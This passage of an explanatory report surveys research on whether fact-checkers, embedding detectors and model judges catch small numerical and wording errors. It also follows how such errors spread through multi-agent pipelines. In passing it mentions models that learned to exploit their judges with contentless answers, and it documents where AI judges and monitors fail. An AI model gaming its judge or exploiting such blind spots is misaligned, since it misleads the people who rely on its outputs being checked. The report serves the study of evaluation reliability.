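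The original model's 9 percent does not mean it rejected the other facts. When it went along with a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. After training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90 percent of the facts, but it acted on them without citing the prompt in at most 20 percent of cases. An answer that repeats 45 mg and cites its source is still wrong, but the next reader can see which document to check.

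## Are near misses still missed when the checker has the evidence?

In principle, a check that compares a claim with the evidence should catch near misses as easily as gross errors. Researchers have tested models on this task for years by giving them a claim and a passage and asking whether the passage supports the claim. They soon found that a model could do well on these tests without using the passage.

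### Verdicts without evidence

FEVER, a dataset from 2018, contains claims that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia articles. A system has to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it, and find the relevant sentences. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that models shown only the claims performed almost as well as the best systems that also read the evidence. The workers had worded true and false claims differently, and the models used those differences to classify the claims.

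*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports results for one model on FEVER claims that Wikipedia either supported or refuted. The model was right 79.1 percent of the time without any evidence, compared with 50 percent for random guessing, and 92.2 percent of the time with the evidence. A high FEVER score was therefore weak evidence that a model compared claims with their sources.

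Researchers responded by building harder tests. One test extended FEVER so that every claim and every passage appeared with each verdict, which made the wording useless as a clue. Models that had relied on wording did much worse, according to *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019). In the FEVER 2.0 contest, "builders" submitted fact-checking systems, "breakers" wrote claims to fool them, and "fixers" then repaired the systems (*TMLab*, 2019). The organisers scored breakers by how badly the systems did on their claims, averaged over all the systems (*Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, 2019). Breakers did not have to use small errors, so the contest did not test whether these were harder to catch than large ones.

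### Two versions of one sentence

The VitaminC dataset, from *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021), came closer to testing near misses. To build it, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay searched Wikipedia's edit history for sentences in which an editor had changed a fact and little else. They collected about 200 million revisions and used a classifier to pick out some 305,000 promising sentences. Annotators confirmed a changed fact in about 107,000 of them.

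For each edit, writers produced two claims where possible. The old sentence supported the first claim and refuted the second, and the new sentence did the reverse. For example, one edit raised the sales figure for Toyota's Prius from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old sentence supported the claim that the Prius had sold fewer than 5 million units, and the new one refuted it. Writers avoided copying exact figures where they could, so that a model couldn't pass just by matching numbers.

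A model that uses the evidence should change its verdict when the sentence changes. A model trained on FEVER did so in only 56 percent of cases. Adding VitaminC examples to its training raised the figure to 86 percent.

These were small models by today's standards, and the result is now mainly of historical interest. It shows that a checker can miss a small difference even when it has the evidence. But Schuster and colleagues did not sort the edits by size, so the result doesn't show whether the models would have noticed larger ones more often.

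### A wrong number beside the right one

In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) started with 260 true claims containing numbers, taken from fact-checking sites. They removed the fact-checkers' summaries from the evidence so that models had to reach their own verdict. They then made the claims false by altering the numbers in several ways, while keeping the evidence the same. Not every alteration suited every claim, so the groups range from 51 claims, for the minus-sign alteration, to 213.

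The table shows the catch rates of three models from 2024 and 2025, which received instructions but no examples. The last row gives their false-alarm rates on the unaltered claims.

| Change to the number | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by 10% and written in words | 86.4% | 83.6% | 56.8% |
| "About" a figure 40–50% too high or too low | 93.5% | 95.3% | 68.2% |
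| A range that leaves out the true number | 92.0% | 93.1% | 75.0% |
| A random number with as many digits | 89.2% | 96.7% | 78.9% |
| A minus sign added to a percentage | 33.3% | 54.9% | 25.5% |
| Digits replaced with # signs | 19.7% | 25.8% | 11.3% |
| *True claims wrongly rejected* | 23.9% | 17.3% | 14.6% |

GPT-5 caught the false approximations slightly more often than the random numbers, and Gemini caught them almost as often. This is only a loose test of whether closeness alone makes an error harder to catch, because the approximations were not very close. Most were off by about 50%, such as 45 mg instead of 30 mg, and a random number is sometimes closer than that.

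The numbers raised by 10 percent were the closest to the truth, and the models missed them more often. For GPT-5, the difference from random numbers was only six claims out of 213, which could be chance. Gemini missed 16.4 percent of the 10 percent errors and 3.3 percent of the random numbers, a fivefold difference, and GPT-4o mini missed about twice as many.

The format could explain some of this, because these numbers were written in words and the evidence usually had digits. GPT-4o mini did accept more true claims when their numbers were in words, so it may have been less strict with them. Gemini accepted slightly fewer, so the format is a poor explanation for its misses.

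The minus signs and masked digits are harder to explain by distance. Minus 4 percent is further from 4 percent than 6 percent is, yet GPT-5 caught only a third of the minus signs. A masked number has no value, so its distance from the truth is undefined, and a claim containing one is arguably incomplete rather than false. Aarnes and Setty read the reasoning that two of the models wrote before answering. The errors got through because these two models often dismissed the minus sign as a typing error, and filled in masked digits from the evidence before approving the claim.

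Models sometimes accepted small differences in the same way. In one altered claim, New York was getting $13,200 in federal money per COVID-19 case, but the figure in the evidence was $12,000. Gemini called the difference minor and accepted the claim. That might be reasonable for a politician's speech but not for a dose of potassium. A comparison check needs a rule for how large a difference matters, and the instructions did not include one.

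Showing a model examples of altered numbers can help it catch more of them, but can also make it reject more true claims. When the prompt included an example of each kind of alteration, the version of Gemini that reasons before answering caught 88.2 percent of the minus-sign errors, up from 58.8 percent, and 86.9 percent of the 10-percent errors, up from 82.6 percent. It also rejected 36.9 percent of the true claims, up from 28.5 percent.

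### Training models to compare

In a follow-up, *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) found the same problem seen earlier with FEVER. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on ordinary true and false claims with their evidence. The trained model accepted 95.8 percent of the true claims in the test, but when they altered the numbers in those claims, it caught less than 9 percent of the alterations. It had learned to approve claims that looked like true ones without checking the numbers.

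Adding altered claims to the training raised the catch rate to 97.7 percent. GPT-5.4 Pro caught 74.0 percent without special training. Much like GPT-5, it caught most false approximations (92.7 percent) and random numbers (90.1 percent) but far fewer minus signs (39.2 percent) and masked digits (17.0 percent).

Aarnes and Setty also sorted the altered claims by how far the new number was from the original. Their test of distance is the most direct among these studies because they measured the distance instead of judging it by eye. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B gave the right verdict.

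| Distance from the original number | Before training | After training on altered claims |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 88.0% | 95.5% |
| 10–25% | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| 25–50% | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| 50–100% | 94.1% | 98.8% |
| More than 100% | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Before training, the model was wrong 12.0 percent of the time on the closest numbers and 3.3 percent of the time on the most distant ones, a ratio of almost four to one. After training, the error rates were 4.5 and 0.4 percent, a ratio of about eleven to one, though the lower rate represents only two mistakes. Training reduced the error rate at every distance, but proportionally less for the closest numbers.

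These figures include many claims that were already false before anyone altered the number. The model could reject those for other reasons, so the figures don't measure only how often it catches the altered number. For claims whose only fault is the number, the effect of distance could be larger or smaller than it appears in the table.

Aarnes and Setty found that the training also made the model worse at handling VitaminC pairs in which only a number in the evidence changed. It classified both versions correctly in 84 percent of pairs before training, but in only 54 percent afterwards. For example, the trained model labelled a sentence giving $24.9 million as support for the claim that something "grossed more than $25 million". It was checking whether the two numbers were roughly equal, although the claim set a minimum.

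A prompt that explained this mistake recovered only about half of the loss. Training on both kinds of example worked much better, raising the figure to 97 percent without hurting performance on altered claims. So a small model can learn to compare numbers very accurately, but it may learn only the kind of comparison its training examples require.

### When wording hides the error

Some detectors measure how similar an answer is to the question or the source instead of reasoning about the claim, which takes less computation than having a large model judge it. They compare *embeddings*, which are lists of several hundred numbers that a model computes from each text. Texts with similar subjects and wording get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity, *cosine similarity*, treats each list as an arrow and depends on the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way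 and 0 when they are at right angles.

A check that uses embeddings compares wording and subject matter rather than facts. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) gives the example question "What is the capital of Australia?" "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both Australian cities that fit the question, so their embeddings are close together. The training that produces embeddings pulls related texts together whether or not they are true.

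To test such detectors on realistic errors, Marín had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory and paired each made-up answer with a verified one of similar length. Marín then checked whether the true answer's embedding was closer to the question's than the false answer's was. Guessing would be right half the time.

The four embedding models passed this test on 69 to 78 percent of the human-written pairs. They passed on 88 to 97 percent of the pairs in HaluEval, a benchmark for which ChatGPT wrote false answers on request. The true and false answers in HaluEval were much less similar to each other, with an average similarity of 0.10 to 0.78, depending on the embedding model, compared with 0.72 to 0.92 for the human-written pairs.

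The human author doesn't seem to be the reason for the lower scores. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote false answers to the same 212 questions, the detectors did about as badly, passing on 73 to 76 percent. One person wrote all the human answers, so another person's mistakes might be easier or harder to detect.

An answer can also be close to a correct one in embedding space while being far from the truth. One of the questions was about GROUP BY, a database command that gathers rows with the same value. The made-up answer described it as a way to split a query between several machines. A programmer would see at once that this is wrong, but the answer has the vocabulary and structure of a correct one. By the same reasoning, changing "30 mg" to "300 mg" or "45 mg" in a sentence should move its embedding very little, so a similarity detector would probably miss both errors.

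A false answer can even be more similar to the question than the true one. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions, each with a true answer and a common misconception. Ranking these answers by their similarity to the question puts a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one only 36.5 percent of the time.

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) set such detectors to catch about 95 percent of false answers and counted how many true answers they also flagged. When the false answers were answers to other questions, the detectors flagged no true answers. They flagged 88 percent of the true answers in RAGTruth, a collection of text that models wrote from sources, and all of those in HaluEval. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, flagged only 7 percent of the true answers in HaluEval, but it caught only 67 percent of the false ones.

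HaluEval was easy for Marín's detectors and impossible for Sinha's because the tasks differed. Marín's detectors compared each answer with the question and only had to pick the better of two, while Sinha's compared answers with their sources and needed one cut-off that worked for all of them. Detectors in real use usually face Sinha's task, because they see one answer at a time.

### Do "subtle" and "evident" mean near and far?

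One recent study seems to contradict the idea that near misses are harder to catch. It used *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of nearly 18,000 texts that six models wrote from supplied sources. Annotators marked each passage that contradicted the source or had no support in it, and labelled the passage "evident" or "subtle".

*Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) describes a detector that hides each word of an answer in turn, looks for a match in the source, and flags the word if the best match is poor. The table shows what share of the marked text the detector caught.

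| Type of error | Answers to questions | News summaries | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported, evident | 87.6% | 50.1% | 75.8% |
| Unsupported, subtle | 91.2% | 37.7% | 82.9% |
| Contradiction, evident | 14.0% | 16.6% | 15.8% |
| Contradiction, subtle | none in the test | 18.3% | 18.3% |

In the last column, the detector caught slightly more of the subtle errors than the evident ones. For unsupported text, this difference comes from the mix of tasks. The detector did much better on answers than on summaries, and answers contained 84 percent of the subtle unsupported text but only 68 percent of the evident kind. If the subtle text had the same mix of tasks as the evident text, its catch rate would fall from 82.9 to about 74 percent, just below the 75.8 percent for evident text. The sample of subtle contradictions is too small to rely on, at only 339 characters, or a few sentences.

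The labels also don't measure how far an error is from the source. Niu and colleagues define an evident contradiction as one that is easy to verify, and they list wrong numbers among the typical cases. In one of their examples, the source gave 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures, and a model's answer gave 20 to 32 weeks. This near miss was labeled "evident". If the source gave 30 mg, 45 mg and 300 mg would both be evident errors under this definition. Subtle unsupported text may not be false, because annotators marked details that were missing from the source even if they might be true.

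The larger gap in the table is between unsupported text and contradictions, and similarity to the source's wording seems to matter here. A contradiction usually repeats most of that wording, so the detector finds a good match for it. Yamada and Arase give this as the reason that contradictions are hard to detect. In one example, the source said that a pharmacists' association opposed certain laws, but the model wrote that it had "urged" them. This reversed the meaning, but the surrounding words were so similar that the detector missed the error.

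### How much of the disadvantage remains

Comparing a claim with its evidence makes near misses much less likely to get through, but it doesn't necessarily make them as easy to catch as gross errors. If the trained Qwen3-8B's error rates were true miss rates, it would miss 4.5 percent of near misses and 0.4 percent of gross errors. Out of 50 errors of each kind, it would leave 2.25 near misses and 0.2 gross errors on average. That is fewer than the 6.25 near misses left by three mediocre checks in the earlier invented example, but near misses would still make up 92 percent of the remaining errors.

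Near misses also get through for different reasons when the checker has the evidence. A model without evidence may accept 45 mg because it has no correct dose to compare it with, as GPT-4o did in ClashEval. A model with the evidence may treat the difference between the two numbers as too small to matter, or apply the wrong test to them. Clear rules and better training can fix much of this second kind of error, but a model that lacks the right figure can only guess.

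These experiments on altered numbers also gave every model the right evidence. In a real pipeline, the search program may return the wrong passage, and such mistakes may let through more near misses than gross errors. The wrong passage could easily give a maximum dose of 45 mg but is very unlikely to give 300 mg, so a checker relying on it would approve the near miss and still reject the gross error.

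## Which wrong answers do model judges accept?

Many model judges see only a question and an answer. Unlike a judge given a passage, even the wrong one, they have nothing to compare the answer with and have to work out for themselves whether it is right. Developers often use judges this way because many tasks they want to automate have no answer key.

Model judges tend to approve too many answers. Gupta and Joshi cite one that accepted 33.6 percent of the wrong answers to a set of competition maths problems and rejected 16.2 percent of the right ones. One exception, a model built to score maths solutions, accepted only 2.0 percent of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2 percent of right ones. Neither result shows whether the accepted errors were near misses.

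### Fifteen models as authors and judges

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested which errors judges accept by having 15 models both answer problems and judge answers. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, all now old.

Each model first answered 4,444 questions from 12 benchmarks, 64 times each. The questions covered maths, college-level knowledge and logical reasoning, and all had known answers. For each model and question, the researchers picked eight of the 64 attempts, four right and four wrong where possible. Every judge read the question and the attempt, but not the known answer, then wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".

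Strong models mostly fail on hard questions, so comparing their errors with those of weak models would also mean comparing a harder set of questions with an easier one. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by measuring catch rates only on questions that each of the 15 models had answered wrongly at least once. They drew one wrong answer per question from each model and averaged the results over eight such draws.

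Judges missed a larger share of errors when the generator was stronger. The judge Qwen2.5-72B missed 32 percent of the wrong maths answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and 83 percent of those written by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. If a batch contained equal numbers of wrong answers from each, 2.6 times as many of the stronger model's would remain after one check. The same trend appeared in all three subjects and with nearly all the judges.

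A stronger model also makes fewer errors. At these rates, Qwen3-32B would still leave fewer undetected errors than Llama-3.1-8B if it made less than 39 percent as many errors overall. In one comparison on 181 maths problems, Gemma2-27B's success rate was 10.3 percentage points higher than that of the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o removed the answers it judged to be wrong, the larger model's lead shrank to 2.5 points.

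Faulty answer keys may explain part of the drop in catch rates. If the key is wrong, a strong model's correct answer counts as an error, and a judge that accepts it appears to have missed that error. Questions with wrong keys could easily end up in the comparison, because even the best models seem to get them wrong. Zhou and colleagues used several programs and two models to recognise correct answers written in an unusual format, but these checks relied on the same keys.

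### One early mistake

Zhou and colleagues suggest that strong models' errors are harder to catch because the reasoning around them is more consistent. In one of their examples, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the probability is 1/36 + 25/36, or 26/36.

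Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but added up all of them, including those with an odd sum, and concluded that an even sum was certain. GPT-4o missed the case where both people pick 2, but did the rest correctly and got 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B, as the judge, rejected Llama's answer and accepted GPT-4o's. It worked out the correct probability, 26/36, while judging Llama's answer, but when it judged GPT-4o's, it repeated the claim that both numbers had to be odd for the sum to be even.

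To test this explanation on a larger scale, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, check 98,782 wrong answers for three kinds of surface error: a contradiction within the answer, a basic mistake in arithmetic or mathematical fact, and a missing final answer. The stronger the generator, the fewer of its wrong answers contained any of these errors.

This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the analysis compared whole models rather than individual answers. Strong models could differ from weak ones in other ways that affect the judge's decisions. For example, their wrong answers could more often match the ones the judge would have given.

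It is also unclear how much an answer's closeness to the truth affects whether judges accept it. In the primes example, the accepted answer was both more consistent and closer to the truth than the rejected one. Zhou and colleagues varied the generator's strength but did not measure how far any answer was from the correct one. Strength is an imperfect substitute for distance, because a consistent argument built on one early mistake can end in a number that is far off.

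The result did hold up under other checks. Two reasoning models, which generate long reasoning before giving a verdict, also caught fewer errors from stronger generators, though their catch rates seem to have fallen only to middling levels. The trend also held for Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, and for two other sets of instructions, one of which told the judge to solve the problem first and then compare answers. That method worked very well in the earlier experiment on school maths (by a different Zhou), but here errors from stronger generators were still harder to catch.

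### Hard questions and bigger judges

Zhou and colleagues found no clear link between how hard a question was and how often the ordinary judges missed errors, though the two reasoning models did catch more errors on easier questions. Difficulty mainly affected how many right answers the judges accepted.

This seems to happen because judges without an answer key often solve the problem themselves and compare the answer with their own, which may be wrong. In one case, a small model correctly answered 1/3 to a question about swapping coloured balls between two bags. GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the correct answer. On hard problems, 39.1 percent of GPT-4o's wrong rejections contained a mistake in its own solution.

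A more capable judge would be expected to make a better key, and on questions of medium difficulty, judges that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers. On hard questions, the benefit mostly disappeared. For maths problems that the 15 models solved only 20 to 30 percent of the time, Qwen3-32B had a success rate of about 60 percent and Qwen2.5-72B about 40 percent. But as judges, both had a balanced accuracy of about 70 percent. (This is the average of the catch rate and the share of right answers accepted, so guessing scores 50 percent.)

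Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model, as filters for other models' answers. GPT-4o was only slightly better on the hardest maths problems and on answers from the strongest generators. In both cases, neither judge raised the share of right answers by more than about ten percentage points. When the strongest generator answered the logical reasoning questions, each judge caught less than half of the errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more than GPT-4o.

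### Wrong steps in olympiad proofs

A final answer can be right even if the argument for it is wrong, and a proof may have no final answer to check. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether judges could find the wrong steps in a proof. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent maths olympiads. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps and marked 780 of them wrong. They graded strictly, also counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or lacked a proper justification.

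GPT-5 was the best of the 29 judges tested, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5 percent on individual steps. Pandit and colleagues report two different averages of the share of wrong steps each judge catches and the share of right steps it accepts. The table shows both shares, calculated from those averages, for four of the judges.

| Judge | Wrong steps caught | Right steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
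| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.1% | 1.6% |

The weaker judges approved nearly everything.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three generators, with 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, and all three models, acting as judges, found its errors the easiest to catch. This agrees with the result of Zhou and colleagues, who tested much weaker models. But the other two generators did not fit this pattern. GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet both models caught fewer of Gemini's errors than of GPT-5's. The strict grading may have made Claude's errors look easier to catch, because a judge that finds one early mistake can reject all the later steps that depend on it.

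Pandit and colleagues looked at some of the steps that one judge, Seed-OSS-36B, wrongly accepted. In one, Gemini made a general claim but proved it for only one value. In another, Claude split a proof into cases and left one out. A reader could easily mistake either step for a sound one, because the work it shows looks right.

Judges improved with more reasoning but not with majority voting. When gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, switched from low to high reasoning effort, its score on a scale that penalises a low catch rate rose from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking the majority verdict of up to 16 low-effort attempts made no meaningful difference, as one would expect if a low-effort judge misses the same errors each time.

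Newer judges also accept incomplete work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 could tell if work on long research and coding tasks met each requirement on a list. A common mistake was to treat partial evidence as proof that a requirement was fully met. The judges also made the opposite mistake of inventing extra requirements, and GPT-5.4 did this often in coding. On average, only 16 to 21 percent of the three judges' errors overlapped, so a second judge might help more here than in the tests where judges shared most of their mistakes.

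*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined wrong answers that passed a basic set of automatic tests. Model judges could recognise many of those written by a very small model, but were much worse at recognising those written by two models from leading labs. The study tested only two such models, so it presents this result as a reason for further research rather than a general law.

Strict checking of each step can catch errors in difficult proofs, even when the format is convincing. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a system on 21 proofs that experts had already classified as valid or invalid. The system checked every step and traced the outside results each proof relied on. It rejected all the invalid proofs, including some that presented false mathematical claims in a rigorous format, but it also failed to verify three of the valid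 ones. The sample was small and hand-picked.

### Plausible and absurd answers to the same question

Unlike these studies, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gave a judge small and large errors on the same question. It used 1,929 questions, each with three wrong answers: a plausible alternative written by GPT-4o, an answer that was on the right topic but clearly wrong, and the answer to a different question.

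The judge model leaned towards approving its own answers but readily rejected clearly wrong ones. The study concludes that this leaning depends on how hard an answer is to evaluate and is not a fixed tendency to approve answers. This is more direct evidence for the hypothesis than any comparison of strong and weak generators, because the questions stayed the same. However, the study sorted answers by plausibility, so a "plausible" answer could still be far from the truth.

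Model judges also seem better at catching errors they can check by calculation. *C2-Faith* (2026) planted faulty steps in chains of reasoning and examined the explanations that o4-mini gave for its verdicts. o4-mini was more likely to catch faulty steps that contained concrete mathematics, such as fractions, roots and sums, than those full of procedural phrases such as "let" and "substitute", which it often accepted with remarks like "directly follows". With nothing to recalculate, the judge may check only whether a step sounds reasonable.

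Some judges accept answers with no content. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which each answer was a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6 percent of these answers, GPT-4o 14.6 percent and OpenAI's o1 6.0 percent. Such answers are rare in ordinary use unless a model has learned to exploit its judge, as in the collapsed training runs described earlier.

### Errors planted in scientific papers

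Researchers often plant errors because they then know exactly what a judge should find. But according to Han, a judge may be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its own generator tends to make. Planted errors can therefore make a judge look better than it would be in use.

They can also make it look worse. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built a test from 713 altered copies of papers accepted by a machine-learning conference, each with one planted error that undermined a central claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 448 of the errors and GPT-5 wrote 265, and some papers appear twice, once with an error from each model. Five models then read each copy and listed up to ten suspicious passages, most serious first.

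GPT-5 did best, but its first choice was the planted error in only 9.0 percent of the copies, and its full list included the error in 39.1 percent. To find the errors on those lists, a human reviewer would have to read eight or nine suspicious passages per paper. The test included no unaltered papers, so it doesn't show how many passages the models would flag in a sound one.

These low figures describe only errors that had already survived screening. Before the test, Xi and colleagues asked the model that wrote each error whether it was too easy, then had a fresh copy of the model look for it. They discarded every error that the first model judged too easy or that the copy found, which left 7 percent of GPT-5's errors and 39 percent of Gemini's. The figures therefore illustrate how hard it is to catch errors that an earlier check has missed, but they are weak evidence about errors in general.

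The filter also complicates the comparison between the two models that wrote the errors. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1, which had written none of them, found 39.3 percent of Gemini's and 28.3 percent of GPT-5's. This could mean that the stronger model writes subtler errors, as Zhou and colleagues' work would suggest, or only that GPT-5 was better at removing its easy ones. Xi and colleagues mention both possibilities. They did not vary the size of the errors, all of which were serious enough to break a main claim.

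### A small change of wording

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (August 2026), Alharbi tested two older open models as reviewers of conference papers. He planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts by altering short passages, but left the contradicting evidence elsewhere in the paper, so the reviewers could have caught the errors by comparing one part of the manuscript with another.

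When asked for an ordinary review, the models caught 12.1 percent of the errors. The table gives an example of each of three kinds of error and shows how often each model caught that kind when it received only the text.

| Original | Altered | Pixtral-Large | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "significantly outperforms the baseline" | The same, with "(p = 0.08)" added | 67% | 28% |
| "a 2.25× speed-up" | "a 2.5× speed-up" | 36% | 1% |
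| "accuracy improves with depth" | "accuracy degrades with depth" | 0% | 0% |

The first error creates a contradiction within a single sentence, because researchers normally call a result significant only if *p* is below 0.05. The models caught it most often, which fits the idea that judges detect surface contradictions. To catch the other two, a reviewer has to remember or look up a result from another page.

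Neither model caught any of the reversed trends. These errors are hard to place on a scale from near miss to gross error, because the altered sentence differs from the original by one word but means the opposite. Changing 2.25 to 2.5 barely changes the meaning, and Pixtral caught over a third of such errors. If errors are ranked by how much they change the meaning, the models did worst on the larger ones.

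A reversed trend can still be plausible. Deeper networks are sometimes more accurate and sometimes less, so common knowledge is not enough to reject either version. The drug label in the earlier example could have the same problem, since three added letters turn "take with food" into "take without food" and a patient would have no reason to doubt it.

Adding a one-sentence instruction to check claims against the results, tables and figures raised the overall catch rate to 22.2 percent. So the models had missed some errors only because they hadn't made the comparison, but even with the instruction they missed most errors. Newer models might do much better. Some groups were small, with only nine errors in the smallest.

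*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges, several of them newer, on small edits that made a scientific claim stronger than its evidence allowed. For example, an edit might extend "may improve performance in this basin" to all basins. Three people independently labelled each pair of sentences, and the researchers kept only edits that a majority agreed had changed the claim as intended. They also made harmless edits, such as reordering clauses, to check whether judges were reacting to any change, regardless of its meaning.

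The judges graded each sentence, and Chen and colleagues converted the grades into verdicts using cut-offs that left a judge's verdict unchanged for at least 90 percent of the harmless edits. With those cut-offs, the verdict changed for only 31.9 percent of the edits that altered the claim. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict for 56.1 percent of them.

The size of an edit poorly predicted whether judges would notice it. Strengthening a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", typically altered the sentence's length by 3.2 percent and changed the verdict 44.5 percent of the time. Removing a condition altered the length by 13.0 percent but changed the verdict only 37.9 percent of the time. Judges were worst at noticing the removal of a hedge such as "may", which changed the verdict 21.0 percent of the time. Models often overstate conclusions in this way when they summarise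 research, so a model judge is a weak safeguard against such errors.

### When the task names the result

Judges did much better on near misses in *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a system that creates practice tasks for AI agents that operate a computer. A task might be to save a document under a certain name in a certain folder. The judge reads the task, lists its key requirements, picks out the most relevant screenshots and decides whether the agent succeeded.

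To test the judge, Xie and colleagues started from attempts that people had confirmed as successful. They altered some to make the result slightly wrong, for example by giving the file an almost correct name or putting it in a similar-looking folder. They changed others in ways that didn't matter, such as resizing a window or opening extra tabs. The judge accepted 12 percent of the near misses and rejected 6 percent of the harmless variants.

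The likely reason is that the task describes the correct result. A judge that knows the file must be called "budget_2025" can compare that name with the one on the screen, whereas a judge of a proof has no such description of each correct step. Xie and colleagues did not run the same judge on tasks with vaguer goals, so the comparison between their result and the others also reflects differences in the models and the material. They also didn't include gross errors, such as an attempt that saved no file. The judge might have caught all of these, in which case near misses would still have been accepted more often, though by a small margin in absolute terms.

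## What happens to a small error as it passes from agent to agent?

An error that gets past a checker can persist, change form or multiply. Suppose a checker approves a dose of 45 mg a day when the correct dose is 30 mg. The error persists if the next program copies 45 mg into a leaflet. It changes form if a program uses the dose to calculate a month's supply and orders 90 tablets instead of 60. The order doesn't include the dose, so a pharmacist would have to work backwards from the number of tablets to compare it with the label. The error multiplies if five other documents take the figure from the leaflet.

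Several 2026 studies examine these effects in systems of *agents*, here meaning models that each have a role in a larger task and pass text to one another.

### From a raw number to an approved report

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested a four-agent pipeline that answers questions about companies' finances. A researcher agent extracts figures from official filings, an analyst calculates growth rates and ratios from them, a writer turns the analysis into a 300-to-500-word report, and a reviewer checks that the report is consistent. Only the researcher sees the filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 numbers in the researcher's output on 140 questions before passing it to the analyst. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40 percent, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

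They illustrate the problem with an example in which Boeing's cost of goods sold is changed from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion, a 12.8 percent increase that is slightly below their stated range. The analyst calculates that costs rose 8.3 percent in a year. The writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chains. The reviewer finds the reasoning sound and approves the report.

The example's numbers imply a cost of about $65.7 billion a year earlier, so the true cost had fallen by 4 percent. An error of one-eighth led to a conclusion that the cost had risen, and to an explanation for an increase that didn't happen. There was no inconsistency for the reviewer to find, because each step followed from the one before.

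Singh and Pawar checked the text after each agent in two ways. GPT-4o, judging the text without sources, looked for suspicious claims, and a simple program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

| Text checked | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by the program | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
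| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become harder to check as they pass from agent to agent. A checker can look up a raw cost in the filing, but it has to reverse a calculation to test a growth rate, and a phrase like "significant cost headwinds" contains no number to look up. The catch rates fit this explanation, since they fell most when the analyst and writer reworked the material and barely changed when the reviewer edited it.

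However, some of the altered numbers may have dropped out of the text. In a later experiment with a different model and no checks, 92.2 percent of the altered numbers appeared in the analyst's text, but only 65.9 percent appeared in the writer's. Short reports leave out figures, and a judge can't flag a missing number. If the first pipeline lost numbers at the same rate, GPT-4o caught about four in five of those still in the writer's text, a slightly higher share than at the start. The fall from 72.0 to 50.9 percent therefore doesn't prove that the errors became harder to see. But a number that drops out can still affect the text, for example through a growth rate calculated from it.

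### Which altered numbers looked wrong

Singh and Pawar also gave the researcher's altered text to four other models, again without sources. The models caught 71 to 98 percent of the altered percentages but only 49 to 86 percent of the altered dollar amounts.

| Model | Dollar amounts (270) | Other large numbers (27) | Percentages (49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 49.3% | 37.0% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.6% | 55.6% | 98.0% |
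| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.1% | 85.2% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.6% | 81.5% | 98.0% |

Their explanation is that a large shift in a percentage often looks absurd, while a cost that is 12.8 percent too high still looks normal for a big company. A plausibility check should work that way, but the comparison doesn't separate the kind of number from the size of the change. Moving a 10 percent profit margin by 3 to 12 points changes it by 30 to 120 percent of its value, usually much more than the dollar amounts were changed. The models may have caught more of the percentages because the changes were larger, or because they can better distinguish normal margins from abnormal ones.

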